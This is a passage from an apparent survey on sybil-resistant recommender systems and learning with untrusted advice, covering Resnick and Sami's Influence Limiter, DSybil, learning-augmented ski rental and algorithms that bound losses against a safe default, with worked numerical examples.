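Suppose the underlying recommender averages all the ratings of an item. The forecast is 0.5, and the target will like the item. An attacker who has just joined, with a reputation of 0.001, rates it 0.1, which moves the forecast to 0.4996 and does 0.0004 of immediate damage. Then an honest rater with full influence rates it 0.9. The recommender averages 0.1 and 0.9, so the forecast ends at 0.5 instead of the 0.9 it would have reached without the attacker. The target's loss is 0.25 instead of 0.01, so the real damage is 0.24, or 600 times the immediate damage.

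The attack also harms the honest rater, who earns almost no reputation for this item instead of the 0.24 she should have earned, because the forecast barely improved after her rating. The attacker can repeat the attack on every item. His reputation shrinks towards zero, but the underlying recommender averages the raw ratings without weighting them by reputation. Over 1,000 items he could do 240 units of damage this way while his immediate damage stays below 0.001.

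Resnick and Sami acknowledge the problem and put it first on their list of future work. They note that traders in real prediction markets can also mislead later traders and profit from the resulting errors, but think this is difficult. A recommender is easier to exploit because it usually applies a well-known formula to the ratings, so an attacker can work out in advance how his rating will change later forecasts.

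The same proof also limits delayed damage. Its third step applies to every account, honest or not, and the changes all the raters make on each item add up to the difference between the starting and final forecasts. With N accounts in total, the final forecasts can therefore be at most N × c/n units worse than the starting forecasts, summed over all items. This bound on regret to the default counts every effect of every rating. Delayed damage can destroy the benefit of good advice, but it can't make the recommender much worse than its default unless N is much larger than n. In the averaging example, the attacker cancels the honest rater's contribution, but the forecast ends at 0.5, where it began.

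The first of Kutty and Sami's two later papers avoids the gap by assuming that each honest expert announces a forecast that combines everything the earlier honest experts knew, with no distortion from attackers. Kutty and Sami call this an "admittedly strong assumption" and say that their definition of damage leaves out the effect of attackers on honest raters' forecasts.

Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, allow false reports to come before, between or after the honest ones. A simple case of their model is a coin with an unknown bias. Each honest rater has seen one toss and reports it. The algorithm adds each report, weighted by the rater's influence, to a tally that starts from a prior, a known distribution of biases. The order of the reports doesn't change the final tally, so an early lie can't reduce the weight of later honest reports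 as it does when a recommender averages the raw ratings.

They then prove that a given lie does at least as much measured damage before an honest report as it does, on average, after one. So an attacker who reports early loses at least as much reputation, on average, as one who waits, and delay no longer hides the harm. This result lets them bound total regret against an algorithm that knows from the start which raters are honest. The bound grows with the number of raters but not with the number of items.

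The proof requires a correct prior and an algorithm that learns the coin's true bias after each item, which is more than a typical website can offer. A film site learns only whether one viewer liked the film, which is a single toss. With single tosses, Kutty and Sami can still limit the damage from lies that arrive after all the honest reports, but they don't know whether a bound on total regret is possible. The regret bound also relies on a condition on how much a rater's gains vary, which they expect to hold in general but don't prove. The 2011 paper shows that a damage limit can cover delayed effects in principle, but the gap remains open for recommenders that learn from ordinary ratings.

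### Evidence from real votes

The case for the Influence Limiter rests on proofs. Neither Resnick and Sami's letter nor Kutty and Sami's two papers test an algorithm on real ratings. The nearest evidence comes from a rival design, which Yu, Shi and colleagues evaluated in *DSybil* on a year of votes from the article site Digg.

DSybil also learns whom to trust from each user's own feedback, but it counts loss as the number of bad items the user reads. It relies on a few heavy voters who share her taste. In the Digg data, which covered 36,103 stories and nearly 45 million votes, five or fewer such voters were enough to cover 60% of the stories, even if only one user in a hundred shared her taste. DSybil stops increasing trust in any voter once the user gets enough help from voters she already trusts, which makes it harder for a patient attacker to build up a reserve of trust.

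Yu and colleagues calculated that at most about 12% of the recommended stories would be bad, even if an attacker cast ten billion false votes on every story. If the user had been on the system for a day before the attack began, the limit fell to about 6%. They calculated both limits by applying a theorem to the voting pattern of real Digg users. The data contained no negative votes, so they treated every real story as good and added an equal number of imaginary bad ones.

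They also simulated attacks, including one by sybils that voted honestly for several days and then dishonestly. The most harmful schedule they found was five honest days followed by one dishonest day, and even this did less harm than the theorem allows.

Yu and colleagues criticise Resnick and Sami's work for assuming that every user votes on every item and in a fixed order. The damage proof needs neither assumption, since an account that skips an item keeps its reputation. DSybil does handle whitewashing better, because its guarantee depends on how many sybils vote on any one item, and an attacker who keeps replacing his accounts doesn't weaken it. To limit votes per item during a heavy attack, the designers would make each account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. They estimate that an attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes on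 one story.

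## What a damage limit costs in discarded information

Under the Influence Limiter, an honest newcomer starts with the same tiny reputation as a false account, so the recommender at first discards most of the information she provides. The amount lost depends on how informative she is and how long she takes to gain full influence.

### How long an honest rater has to wait

A rater's informativeness, h, is the expected fall in loss per item if her rating counted in full. Under squared error, if the forecast before her rating is q and she correctly puts the chance that the target likes the item at u, then h = (q − u)². In the running example, the forecast for a book is 0.5 and she reports 0.9. If the target likes nine out of ten such books, h = (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16. A rater who repeats the existing forecast has an h of zero, however well she knows the book.

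With n = 1,000 and c = 1, her reputation has to grow from 0.001 to 1. A correct rating multiplies it by 1.24 and a wrong one by 0.44, so someone who is always right needs 33 ratings. For someone who is right 90% of the time, the average growth in the logarithm of her reputation is

0.9 × ln 1.24 + 0.1 × ln 0.44 ≈ 0.11 per rating

The logarithm has to rise by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which takes about 62 ratings at that rate.

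Resnick and Sami prove that under squared error this average growth is always at least h/2. The logarithm has to rise by λ = ln(n/c), so the wait is at most about 2λ/h ratings, or 86 in this example. During the wait, the recommender ignores at most h units of information per rating. Multiplying the two makes h cancel:

ignored information per honest rater ≤ (2λ/h) × h = 2 ln(n/c)

The bound is therefore the same for weak and strong raters, about 13.8 units here. The 90% rater wastes about 62 × 0.16, or 10 units. A rater who can only say 0.6 when the forecast is 0.5 has an h of 0.01 and needs about 1,360 ratings, so she wastes nearly 14 units. Although the totals are similar, the weaker rater has to wait 22 times as long and may stop using the site before then.

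Because the cost is logarithmic, a designer can plan for far more false accounts without making honest raters wait much longer:

| False accounts allowed for (n), with c = 1 | Wait if always right | Wait if right 90% of the time | General limit on the wait, 2λ/h | Limit on ignored information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 ratings | 62 | 86 | 13.8 units |
| 1 million | 65 | 124 | 173 | 27.6 |
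| 1 billion | 97 | 186 | 259 | 41.4 |

The damage limit applies once to the whole attack, but each honest rater has her own waiting period. If the raters' separate bounds add up, the worst-case total with 50 honest raters is c + 100 × ln(n/c). For n = 1,000, this is about 692 units when c is 1 and about 330 when c is 100, the value that minimises the total. A designer who cared only about the total would therefore choose c = 100, which lets an attacker do a hundred times as much damage as c = 1.

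### Why no rule can avoid the cost

*The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. A cleverer algorithm might recognise honest raters sooner, but it cannot reduce the worst-case loss below this order.

The proof uses attackers who guess at random. A simplified version shows why guessing is enough. Each of the 1,000 random profiles from the previous section rates its own series of items. After five items, about 31 profiles will have been right every time, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from an expert. A guess that counts in full does 0.16 units of damage on average, because it is as likely to add 0.56 to the loss as to subtract 0.24.

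Suppose the system gives an account full influence after k correct ratings in a row and removes it at the first mistake. About 1,000/2^k guessers will reach that point, and each will make two more guesses on average before being wrong. Together they do about 320/2^k units of damage. When k is 8, this is 1.25 units, which exceeds the limit of 1, so k must be at least 9. An expert who is never wrong must also wait for nine ratings, because a shorter streak could too easily be luck. Each doubling of n adds one rating to the wait.

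The Influence Limiter makes her wait for 33 ratings instead of nine. There is a similar gap between the two general bounds, which Resnick and Sami say match except for a constant factor. They leave open whether a better algorithm or a tighter proof could close it.

If the number of false accounts is unlimited, so is log(n/c), and the system has to discard everything honest raters know. Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can withstand an attacker with unlimited sybils. But a recommender can tolerate a large finite number. A website that expects 1,000 new false accounts every month for twenty years could set n at 240,000, and honest raters would wait only about 80% longer than if n were 1,000.

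### How DSybil copes with unlimited accounts

This result doesn't apply to DSybil, the rival design from the previous section, because Yu and colleagues make two assumptions that the impossibility proof doesn't. The first is that at most M false accounts vote on any one item, although M may be in the billions. The second is that a small number, D, of honest users, whom they call critical guides, share the user's taste and between them vote for a large share of the good items.

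Every account starts with no trust. If the voters for some item have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil recommends that item. Otherwise it picks one at random. When the user likes a random pick, DSybil splits half a unit of trust among the item's voters who have none, then doubles the trust of all the item's voters. When she dislikes an item, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

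An attacker who opens more accounts still gets no more than the half unit, because the extra accounts only divide it into smaller shares. A guide's share may also be tiny, but it grows quickly by doubling. With ten billion false votes on every item, each guide needs about 36 doublings. Once the guides have enough trust, DSybil makes few random picks, so it gives out little new trust for an attacker to collect.

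The resulting bound on the number of bad items the user reads is of order D × log M. Suppose M is ten billion, half of the items are good, and five guides cover 60% of the good ones. Yu and colleagues' formula then gives at most 1,200 bad items on average, however long the attack lasts. If M is a million, the limit falls only to about 730. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order D × log M under the same assumptions. Their lower bound for the ten-billion case is about 80 items, so the constants in the two bounds are far apart here too.

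The limit depends heavily on the assumption about honest voters. Yu and colleagues estimate that if all Digg users had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240 guides to cover 60% of the stories. The limit would then be 57,600 bad items, which a user reading 20 stories a day would take nearly eight years to read. Having ten times as many honest users would reduce the limit only slightly, but if each honest user voted on ten times as many items, it would fall to about a tenth.

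| | Influence Limiter | DSybil |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts | At most n, counting all that the attacker ever uses | Any number over time, but at most M on one item |
| Honest raters | No assumption | A few heavy voters share the user's taste |
| Guarantee | Net immediate damage of at most c | A limit on all bad items read, of order D × log M |
| Can the designer choose the limit? | Yes, by setting c | No |

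The cap on votes per item allows the attacker to keep replacing his accounts, and the heavy voters make the limit low enough to be useful. DSybil doesn't separately limit the damage from an attack, because its count of bad items includes those the user would have read without one.

*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) relies on a third assumption, that manipulators produce at most a fraction r of the data. It proves that, for a class of recommenders called linear, manipulators can distort the predictions for a user who has rated k products by at most (1/k) × ln(1/(1 − r)). If 90% of the data is false, the limit is 0.23 after ten ratings and 0.023 after a hundred, because each additional rating makes it clearer which data fit the user's taste. But an attacker who can open accounts freely can bring r close to 1, which makes the limit too large to be useful.

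### A forecast with no track record

All of these systems learn from experience which advisers to trust, which isn't possible in a one-off decision. The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and she doesn't know how long the season will last. If she rents for b − 1 days and then buys, she never pays more than twice what she would have paid with perfect foresight. No deterministic rule has a better worst case.

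Suppose someone gives her a forecast of the season's length. She could buy on the first day if the forecast is at least b days and otherwise rent throughout. This is ideal if the forecast is right, but a false forecast of a short season could leave her renting for years. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) proposes a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. (This λ is unrelated to the ln(n/c) of the Influence Limiter.) If the forecast is at least b days, she buys on day λb, and if it is shorter, she buys on day b/λ. She pays at most 1 + λ times the ideal cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong.

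For skis that cost 100:

| λ | Buying day after a long forecast | Buying day after a short forecast | Highest cost if right | Highest cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 times the ideal | 2 times the ideal |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

In this literature, consistency means the guarantee for a correct forecast, and robustness means the guarantee for any forecast. A skier can also set the robustness limit first, as Resnick and Sami do with damage. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) starts from the highest cost ratio r that she will accept, which limits the buying day to between b/(r − 1) and b × (r − 1), and then uses the forecast to choose a day in that range. If she accepts a ratio of 3, she has to buy between day 50 and day 200, as in the row for λ = 0.5.

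*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) shows that no deterministic rule improves on this trade-off when b is large. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season. To pay no more than 1 + λ times the ideal cost if the forecast is right, the skier must buy by about day λb. If an adversary ends the season on the day she buys, she has paid about λb + b, which is 1 + 1/λ times the λb that renting would have cost. The difficulty is the same as with the lucky guessers, because she must act before she can tell good advice from bad.

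She can do better by choosing the buying day at random. With λ at 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule has an expected cost of at most about 1.27 times the ideal if the forecast is right and 2.54 times if it is wrong. A deterministic rule that achieved 1.27 with a correct forecast could cost up to 4.7 times the ideal with a wrong one. Wei and Zhang prove that the randomised trade-off is also essentially the best possible. The same trade-off occurs in other problems. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) extends it to choosing points in a network as it grows, so that every link touches a chosen point.

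### When the trade-off is milder

These are worst cases over every possible forecast, and some forecasts are less risky than others. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) looks for the best pair of guarantees for each forecast separately. If skis cost 100 and λ is 0.1, a forecast of 60 days makes Kumar and colleagues' rule delay buying until day 1,000. Buying on day 100 instead reduces the worst ratio from 11 to 2, and it is just as good if the forecast is right, because the season ends before then. The delay does help when a forecast is slightly too low. If the forecast is 95 days and the season lasts 105, a skier who delays pays 105, while one who buys on day 100 pays 199.

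If the skier measures her extra cost in money instead of as a ratio, she can follow a perfect forecast exactly without making her worst case any worse. Suppose she buys on the first day after a long forecast and on day 100 after a short one. She pays the ideal cost if the forecast is right and at most 99 more if the forecast is wrong, which is also the most she could overpay by ignoring it.

The same conflict arises when the forecast gives probabilities for different season lengths. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) measure how much more a skier pays than someone who knows the true probabilities and plans optimally. Their rule finds the best buying day according to the forecast, then waits another √b days, but buys earlier if the forecast gives only a small chance of the season lasting that long. The extra cost is of order √b if the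 forecast is right and b × log b if it is badly wrong. They prove that any rule with the first guarantee can incur the second cost. A skier who ignores the forecast and buys on the first day never pays more than b extra, so achieving the √b guarantee raises the worst-case extra cost by a factor of order log b.

Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, assume that the probabilities may come from a malicious source. They calculate the best buying day as if the forecast were true, then move it, if necessary, into the range from λb to b/λ. Suppose skis cost b = 3, λ is 1/3, and the season has an 80% chance of lasting one day and a 20% chance of lasting five. The best plan is to rent on the first day and buy if the season continues, at an average cost of 1.6. Day 2 is within the permitted range of 1 to 9, so the skier can follow this plan. Kumar and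 colleagues' rule would either buy on day 1, at a cost of 3, or wait until day 9, which means renting throughout at an average cost of 1.8. In simulations with correct forecasts, Kim and Fan's methods performed roughly 5–20% better than adapted versions of earlier rules with the same worst-case guarantees.

### What repetition changes

A skier who faces the same choice every year can change λ from one year to the next. Suppose skis last one season and cost 100, and the forecast is always for a long season and always right. With λ fixed at 0.1, she rents for nine days, buys on day 10, and pays 109 instead of 100. Guarding against a wrong forecast therefore costs her 9 units a year, or 900 over a century.

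But at the end of each season she knows how long it lasted, so she can work out what every other value of λ would have cost. This is the full-information setting of online learning, with values of λ in place of advisers. In *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022), Khodak, Talwalkar and colleagues use algorithms from the same family as Hedge to learn both the forecast and how far to trust it. They compare the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight, using upper bounds on the costs instead of the costs themselves. Total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of seasons, so the average per season tends to zero. Caution still adds to her costs while she is learning, but the extra cost per season shrinks if the adviser turns out to be reliable.

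The Influence Limiter gives a stronger result for raters who stay equally informative. The total information it ignores from an honest rater stops growing at about 2 ln(n/c), however long she keeps rating. Each correct rating makes luck a less likely explanation for her record, so the system soon stops limiting her influence. However, each new rater has to build a record from nothing.

Start-up losses can also recur with different kinds of forecast from the same source. *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (2023) considers forecasts that give a range for the season's length and a probability that the range is wrong. Its algorithm groups similar forecasts and runs a separate learner for each group. It can therefore learn to trust narrow ranges and distrust wide ones, but experience with one group doesn't shorten the learning period for another.

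Repetition helps less when other people react to what the learner does, because the learner's early caution can change how they behave later. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a repeated game against an opponent who is also learning. The player has advice about which strategy to commit to, given how the opponent will respond. Ideally, she would earn close to the most she could by committing to a strategy when the advice is accurate, and have no regret when it isn't. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee both in every game and against every no-regret opponent. Its proof uses an opponent who steers the player away from the actions that would have made the advice useful.

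## Having both: constant loss against a safe default and low regret to the best adviser

The Influence Limiter is designed first to cap damage and then to waste as little good information as possible. Even-Dar and colleagues started instead from the usual goal of low regret to the best adviser and asked how little a learner could lose relative to a fixed default while achieving it. Their default is any fixed mixture of the advisers, such as an equal share for each, and they aim to keep regret to it constant however long the game lasts. That regret includes harm from honest advisers who perform badly for a while as well as harm from attackers.

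### Why standard algorithms fall behind

In the earlier example of two advisers who take turns being right, the multiplicative weights algorithm keeps shifting weight towards whichever adviser is about to be wrong. Because of these shifts, over 10,000 rounds at the standard learning rate of about 0.0083, the learner loses 10.4 units more than a default that splits its weight evenly. Even-Dar and colleagues point out that adding a third adviser who always forecasts the average doesn't solve the problem, because the weights on the other two still swing.

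A lower learning rate reduces these losses, but the learner takes longer to recognise a good adviser. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that for a wide class of algorithms, the regret to the best adviser multiplied by the regret to the default is at least of order T. An algorithm belongs to this class if, when there are two advisers and exactly one is right in each round, its weights depend only on how far one leads the other. The class includes Hedge and several related algorithms.

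Kapralov and Panigrahy (2018) give a short proof of the same kind of limit in *Prediction strategies without loss*. Suppose the learner starts with at most half its trust in adviser A and first raises this to three quarters when A leads by Δ rounds. If A is right in every round, the learner loses at least a quarter of a unit in each of the first Δ rounds, so its total regret is at least Δ/4.

Now suppose A is right for Δ rounds, then B is right for Δ rounds, and the cycle repeats. A's lead over B rises and falls through the same values, so most of the learner's gains and losses cancel. They don't cancel completely, because the learner had at most half its trust in A when A's run began and three quarters when it ended. It therefore loses at least a quarter of a unit per cycle. There are about T/(2Δ) cycles, so the learner finishes at least T/(8Δ) behind an even split. Multiplying the two regret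 bounds cancels Δ and leaves T/32. A learner of this type that never loses more than 1 unit to the default must therefore have a total regret of at least T/32, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Giving the default a heavy starting weight may reduce the loss only slightly. Suppose Hedge starts with 99% on the default and 1% on a single adviser, who needs a lead of about 550 rounds before the two have equal shares. An adversary can give the adviser that lead, alternate which of the two is right for the next 8,900 rounds, and then take the lead away. The learner's gains while the lead grows cancel its losses while the lead shrinks, and it loses 9.3 units in the alternating rounds instead of 10.4. To rule out this attack through the starting weights alone, the learner would have to require a lead of more than 5,000 rounds, so it would largely ignore even a perfect adviser for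 half the game. Kapralov and Panigrahy likewise conclude that a starting weight heavy enough to protect the default makes total regret proportional to T.

### Paying for risk with earlier gains

To get past this limit, a learner must respond differently to the same lead depending on how it arose. Even-Dar and colleagues' main algorithm, Phased Aggression, does this by restarting. It mixes the default with a standard learner, such as Hedge, whose total regret is known to be at most R.

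1. In the first phase, the standard learner gets a share of 1/R and the default gets the rest.
2. The phase continues until the best adviser has beaten the default by 2R since the phase began.
3. The standard learner then restarts from scratch with twice its previous share, and a new phase begins. Once its share reaches 1, it runs alone until the end.

Suppose R is 128. In the first phase, the standard learner can fall at most 128 units behind the default, and since its share is 1/128, the mixture can fall at most 1 unit behind. If the phase ends, the best adviser is 256 units ahead of the default. The standard learner is at most 128 behind him, so it is at least 128 ahead of the default, and the mixture is at least 1 unit ahead. The second phase puts 2 units at risk, but the learner has already gained one of them. The same thing happens at every later stage:

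| Phase | Standard learner's share | Most the mixture can lose to the default in this phase | Least it has gained in earlier phases | Worst net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/128 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/32 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 64 | 63 | 1 |
| 8 (last) | 1 | 128 | 127 | 1 |

If the advisers are no better than the default, the first phase never ends, and the learner never risks more than its first unit.

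The drawback is slow progress when an adviser is good. The mixture can fall up to 2R behind the best adviser in each phase, so total regret can reach 2R(log₂ R + 1), which is 2,048 units here instead of 128. If one adviser beats the default by 0.2 in every round, each phase lasts 1,280 rounds, and the standard learner gets full weight only after 8,960 rounds. By then the adviser is 1,792 units ahead of the default, while the mixture is guaranteed a lead of only 127.

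Even-Dar and colleagues' other algorithm, D-Prod, avoids restarts. It treats the default as an extra adviser with almost all the starting weight, 1 − η, and the other advisers share the remaining η. After each round, it multiplies every adviser's weight by 1 + η × (the amount by which that adviser beat the default), so the default's own weight never changes.

The loss guarantee has a short proof. In each round the total weight is multiplied by 1 + η × (the learner's margin over the default). The total never falls below the default's weight, 1 − η, so the learner's margins add up to at least ln(1 − η)/η, which is about −1 when η is small. With ten advisers and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.015. The learner then loses at most 1.01 units to the default, and its total regret is at most about 580, compared with a bound of about 300 for ordinary multiplicative weights.

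D-Prod also relies on a heavy starting weight on the default, but its update rule makes that weight effective. When an adviser and the default take turns being right, the adviser's weight is multiplied by 1 + η and then by 1 − η, so it shrinks slightly with every pair of rounds. Under Hedge it would return to its earlier value. The adviser therefore loses influence during the adversary's long middle stretch.

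### The smallest possible price

Keeping the loss against the default constant requires some extra regret to the best adviser. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm with total regret of order √T must, on some sequence, fall behind the default by order √T. Their adversary makes the trailing adviser right next if the learner shifts its weight quickly towards the leader, and makes the leader right again if the learner shifts slowly.

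This theorem describes how the loss grows but gives little information about its size. For a learner whose total regret is at most √T, the proof shows only that the loss to the default is at least about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ times √T, a bound that is negligible for any realistic game.

Kapralov and Panigrahy found the best possible trade-off, up to constant factors. For a chosen small Z, a learner can limit its loss relative to the default to order Z√T, with total regret of order √(T log(1/Z)). Ignoring constants, a standard learner over 10,000 rounds could have a regret of about 100 relative to both the default and the best adviser. Cutting the worst loss relative to the default from 100 to 1 raises total regret to about 215, and cutting it to 0.01 raises total regret to about 303.

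They explain the algorithm through a gambler who bets each day on whether a stock will rise or fall. Her default is not to bet. She keeps a score of rises minus falls, giving older days less weight. She bets almost nothing while the score is small enough to be due to chance. Once the score is well above √T, her bets increase steeply to the maximum.

The proof tracks the area under the curve of bet size against score. Each day her winnings are at least the change in this area, apart from a tiny shortfall, and the shortfalls add up to at most order Z√T. The area starts at zero and can't become negative, so her total loss is also at most order Z√T. The score has to discount older days, because if she bets according to the plain difference between rises and falls, the earlier limit applies and the product of the two regrets is at least order T.

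Coin flips show why no gambler can do much better. Suppose the stock follows a fair coin for 10,000 days, and she has promised to finish within 100 units of someone who bets on a rise every day. Every betting strategy breaks even on average. But about 2.3% of the time the constant bettor wins at least 200 units, so the gambler must win at least 100. Those cases add at least 2.3 units to her average winnings, so her losses in the other cases must reduce the average by at least as much. If she promises only to finish within 200 units, the same calculation uses cases where the constant bettor wins at least 400. These happen about once in 32,000 games, so the losses needed to offset them reduce her average by only about 0.006 units.

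For the case of two advisers, Koolen, in *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, works out the trade-off exactly. If one of the two is the default, his formula gives these values for 10,000 rounds:

| Regret to the default | Smallest achievable regret to the other adviser |
|---|---|
| 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 195 |
| 0.1 | 272 |
| 0 | 10,000 |

Reducing the permitted loss from 1 unit to a tenth of a unit raises the regret to the other adviser by 77 units, but allowing no loss at all makes that adviser useless. Koolen also shows that using starting weights in a more sophisticated way than Hedge does can give both kinds of protection, though less efficiently. With a regret of 1 to the default, this method allows a regret of about 303 to the other adviser, although 195 is achievable.

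If the learner has to follow one adviser at a time instead of blending their forecasts, these guarantees concern expected loss. Kapralov and Panigrahy prove that a gambler who can bet only whole units, and whose regret is at most a fraction ε of the number of rounds, has about a δ chance of losing an amount of order ln(1/δ)/ε. For a regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.02, so ignoring constants she has about a 1% chance of losing 230 units. Her expected loss can still be close to zero because she wins in other games, but someone who plays only once may care more about the possible loss of 230 units.

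The default can also be an algorithm with a guarantee, like the ski-rental rule that never costs more than twice the ideal. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, extend Kapralov and Panigrahy's method to this case and account for the loss from switching between options. One of their examples is a computer that can keep k pages of data in fast memory and must fetch any others. A known randomised rule makes at most 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) times as many fetches as necessary with perfect foresight. When k is 100, that is about ten times as many, which is weak protection if the same few pages are always in demand. Their combined algorithm keeps this guarantee and also does nearly as well as the best fixed set of pages over any sufficiently long stretch.

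### When the learner sees only its own result

All these algorithms need full information. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) proves that guaranteeing low regret to a safe default raises regret to the other actions far more under bandit feedback. If a learner choosing among K actions keeps its regret to one of them to at most B, its regret to some other action can be as high as order TK/B.

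A rough calculation explains this. Suppose an alternative with noisy results differs from the default by ε per round. The learner needs about 1/ε² trials to tell whether it is better or worse. If it is worse, the learner loses about 1/ε in total during these trials. A learner allowed to lose only B therefore can't investigate differences much smaller than 1/B. Missing an improvement of that size adds T/B to its regret over T rounds.

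With two actions and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, limiting the loss against the default to 100 allows a regret of 100 to the other action. Limiting it to 10 raises that regret to 1,000, and limiting it to 1 raises it to 10,000, the most the learner could lose. With full information, Koolen's figure for a limit of 1 was 195. Lattimore calls his own results "elegant, but disappointing". They are particularly discouraging for his example of a company that wants to try new strategies while doing almost no worse than it would with its existing one.

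The impossibility applies when the default is a single action. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by assuming that the default picks actions at random, each with probability at least δ. The learner can then gather information about every action while following the default.

Their algorithm runs Phased Aggression on losses estimated as in the standard bandit method. Until the last phase, the default keeps at least about half the weight, so the learner divides by probabilities at least of order δ and the estimates stay bounded. The expected loss relative to the default is at most 1, and total regret is at most of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors.

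They also prove that any algorithm with constant loss has a worst-case total regret of at least order √(T/δ). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm's upper bound is 300 and the lower bound is 173 if δ is 1/3. If δ is 0.01, as for a company that uses its existing strategy 99% of the time and a new one 1% of the time, the bounds are 10,000 and 1,000. The algorithm's guarantee is then worthless, although the lower bound doesn't rule out a useful one.

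Kapralov and Panigrahy had already obtained near-zero expected loss under bandit feedback when the default is an equal mixture of all N options. Their total regret was of order N^(1/3) × T^(2/3), with a logarithmic factor. For ten options and a million rounds, this is about 21,500, compared with 10,000 for Müller and colleagues' bound, again ignoring constants and logarithms. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) extends Phased Aggression to delayed bandit feedback, as when a doctor must treat new patients before learning how earlier ones fared.

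### Safe play against weak opponents

Müller and colleagues developed their algorithm for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a symmetric game of this kind, a player has a natural default, the minimax strategy, which never loses on average whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing each move at random a third of the time. However, this strategy only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock.

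A standard no-regret algorithm would learn to play paper, but a clever opponent could win an amount of order √T from it over T rounds. If a player uses the minimax strategy as the default in Phased Aggression, her expected loss over the whole match is at most a constant. She can still win an amount proportional to T against an opponent who keeps making the same exploitable mistake.

Müller and colleagues tested this on Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards. The minimax strategy never uses some actions, so they limited their algorithm to the ones it does use. Each of these then had a probability of at least 1/3. This keeps the player safe, but she can't exploit an opponent's mistakes when doing so requires an excluded action.

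In matches of 1,000 rounds, repeated five times, neither Müller and colleagues' algorithm nor the minimax strategy lost money, and both won money from a standard no-regret algorithm. They also tested all three against players with specific weaknesses. When the opponent bluffed every time he held a jack, the minimax player gained nothing from his mistake. The standard algorithm lost money at first, then began to win steadily. Their algorithm stayed close to the minimax result until it had enough evidence, then won at about the same rate as the standard algorithm. Against an opponent who played at random in a fifth of the rounds and well in the others, their algorithm did only slightly better than minimax. Kuhn poker is a tiny game, so these results illustrate the theorem but don't show how the method would perform in a full-sized game.

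*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) limits risk separately in each round. Every strategy the player uses, even one she tries only to learn about her opponent, must have a worst-case expected result within a fixed amount ρ of a trusted strategy's. This suits situations where a gain in one round can't make up for a loss in another. But if ρ is 0.01 units, the permitted losses could add up over 10,000 rounds to leave the player 100 units below the trusted strategy's guaranteed result, whereas Phased Aggression would risk about 1 unit in total.

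Another possible benchmark is the best result a player could guarantee if she knew the game and always made the same move. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) achieves regret against this benchmark that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, even though the player has to learn the rules as she plays. How much this protects her depends on the game. In some games, a single fixed move is as safe as the minimax strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed move can lose every round, so the benchmark is the worst possible result and the guarantee gives no protection.

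### When the learner doesn't know how long the game will last

The learner needs R, the bound on the standard learner's regret, to set up Phased Aggression, and R normally depends on the number of rounds. Hu and colleagues remove this requirement with COMPASS-Hedge, which works under full information. It starts with a regret budget of 2 in place of R. Whenever Hedge's observed regret exceeds the budget, it at least doubles the budget and goes back to putting most of its weight on the default.

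These resets weaken the guarantee. There can be about log T of them, and the learner can lose order log T to the default between consecutive resets. The theorem therefore bounds regret to the default at order log² T, which the abstract describes as constant up to logarithmic factors. If we use natural logarithms and ignore constants, this is 85 units over 10,000 rounds, only slightly less than the √T of 100 that a standard algorithm might lose. The advantage is clear only in longer games, such as one of a million rounds, where log² T is 191 and √T is 1,000.

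The bound on total regret is of order √(T log N) × log² T for N advisers, and it assumes that the adversary doesn't react too strongly to the learner's past choices. The bound on regret to the default holds without this assumption.

Hu and colleagues also tested COMPASS-Hedge on daily data for S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. Its regret was much lower than that of two versions of Hedge, whether measured against NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight, or against SPY, a fund that tracks the index. The test covers one decade in one market, so it gives little evidence of how the algorithm would do in a period without such a clear winner.

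### Why the Influence Limiter pays only a logarithm

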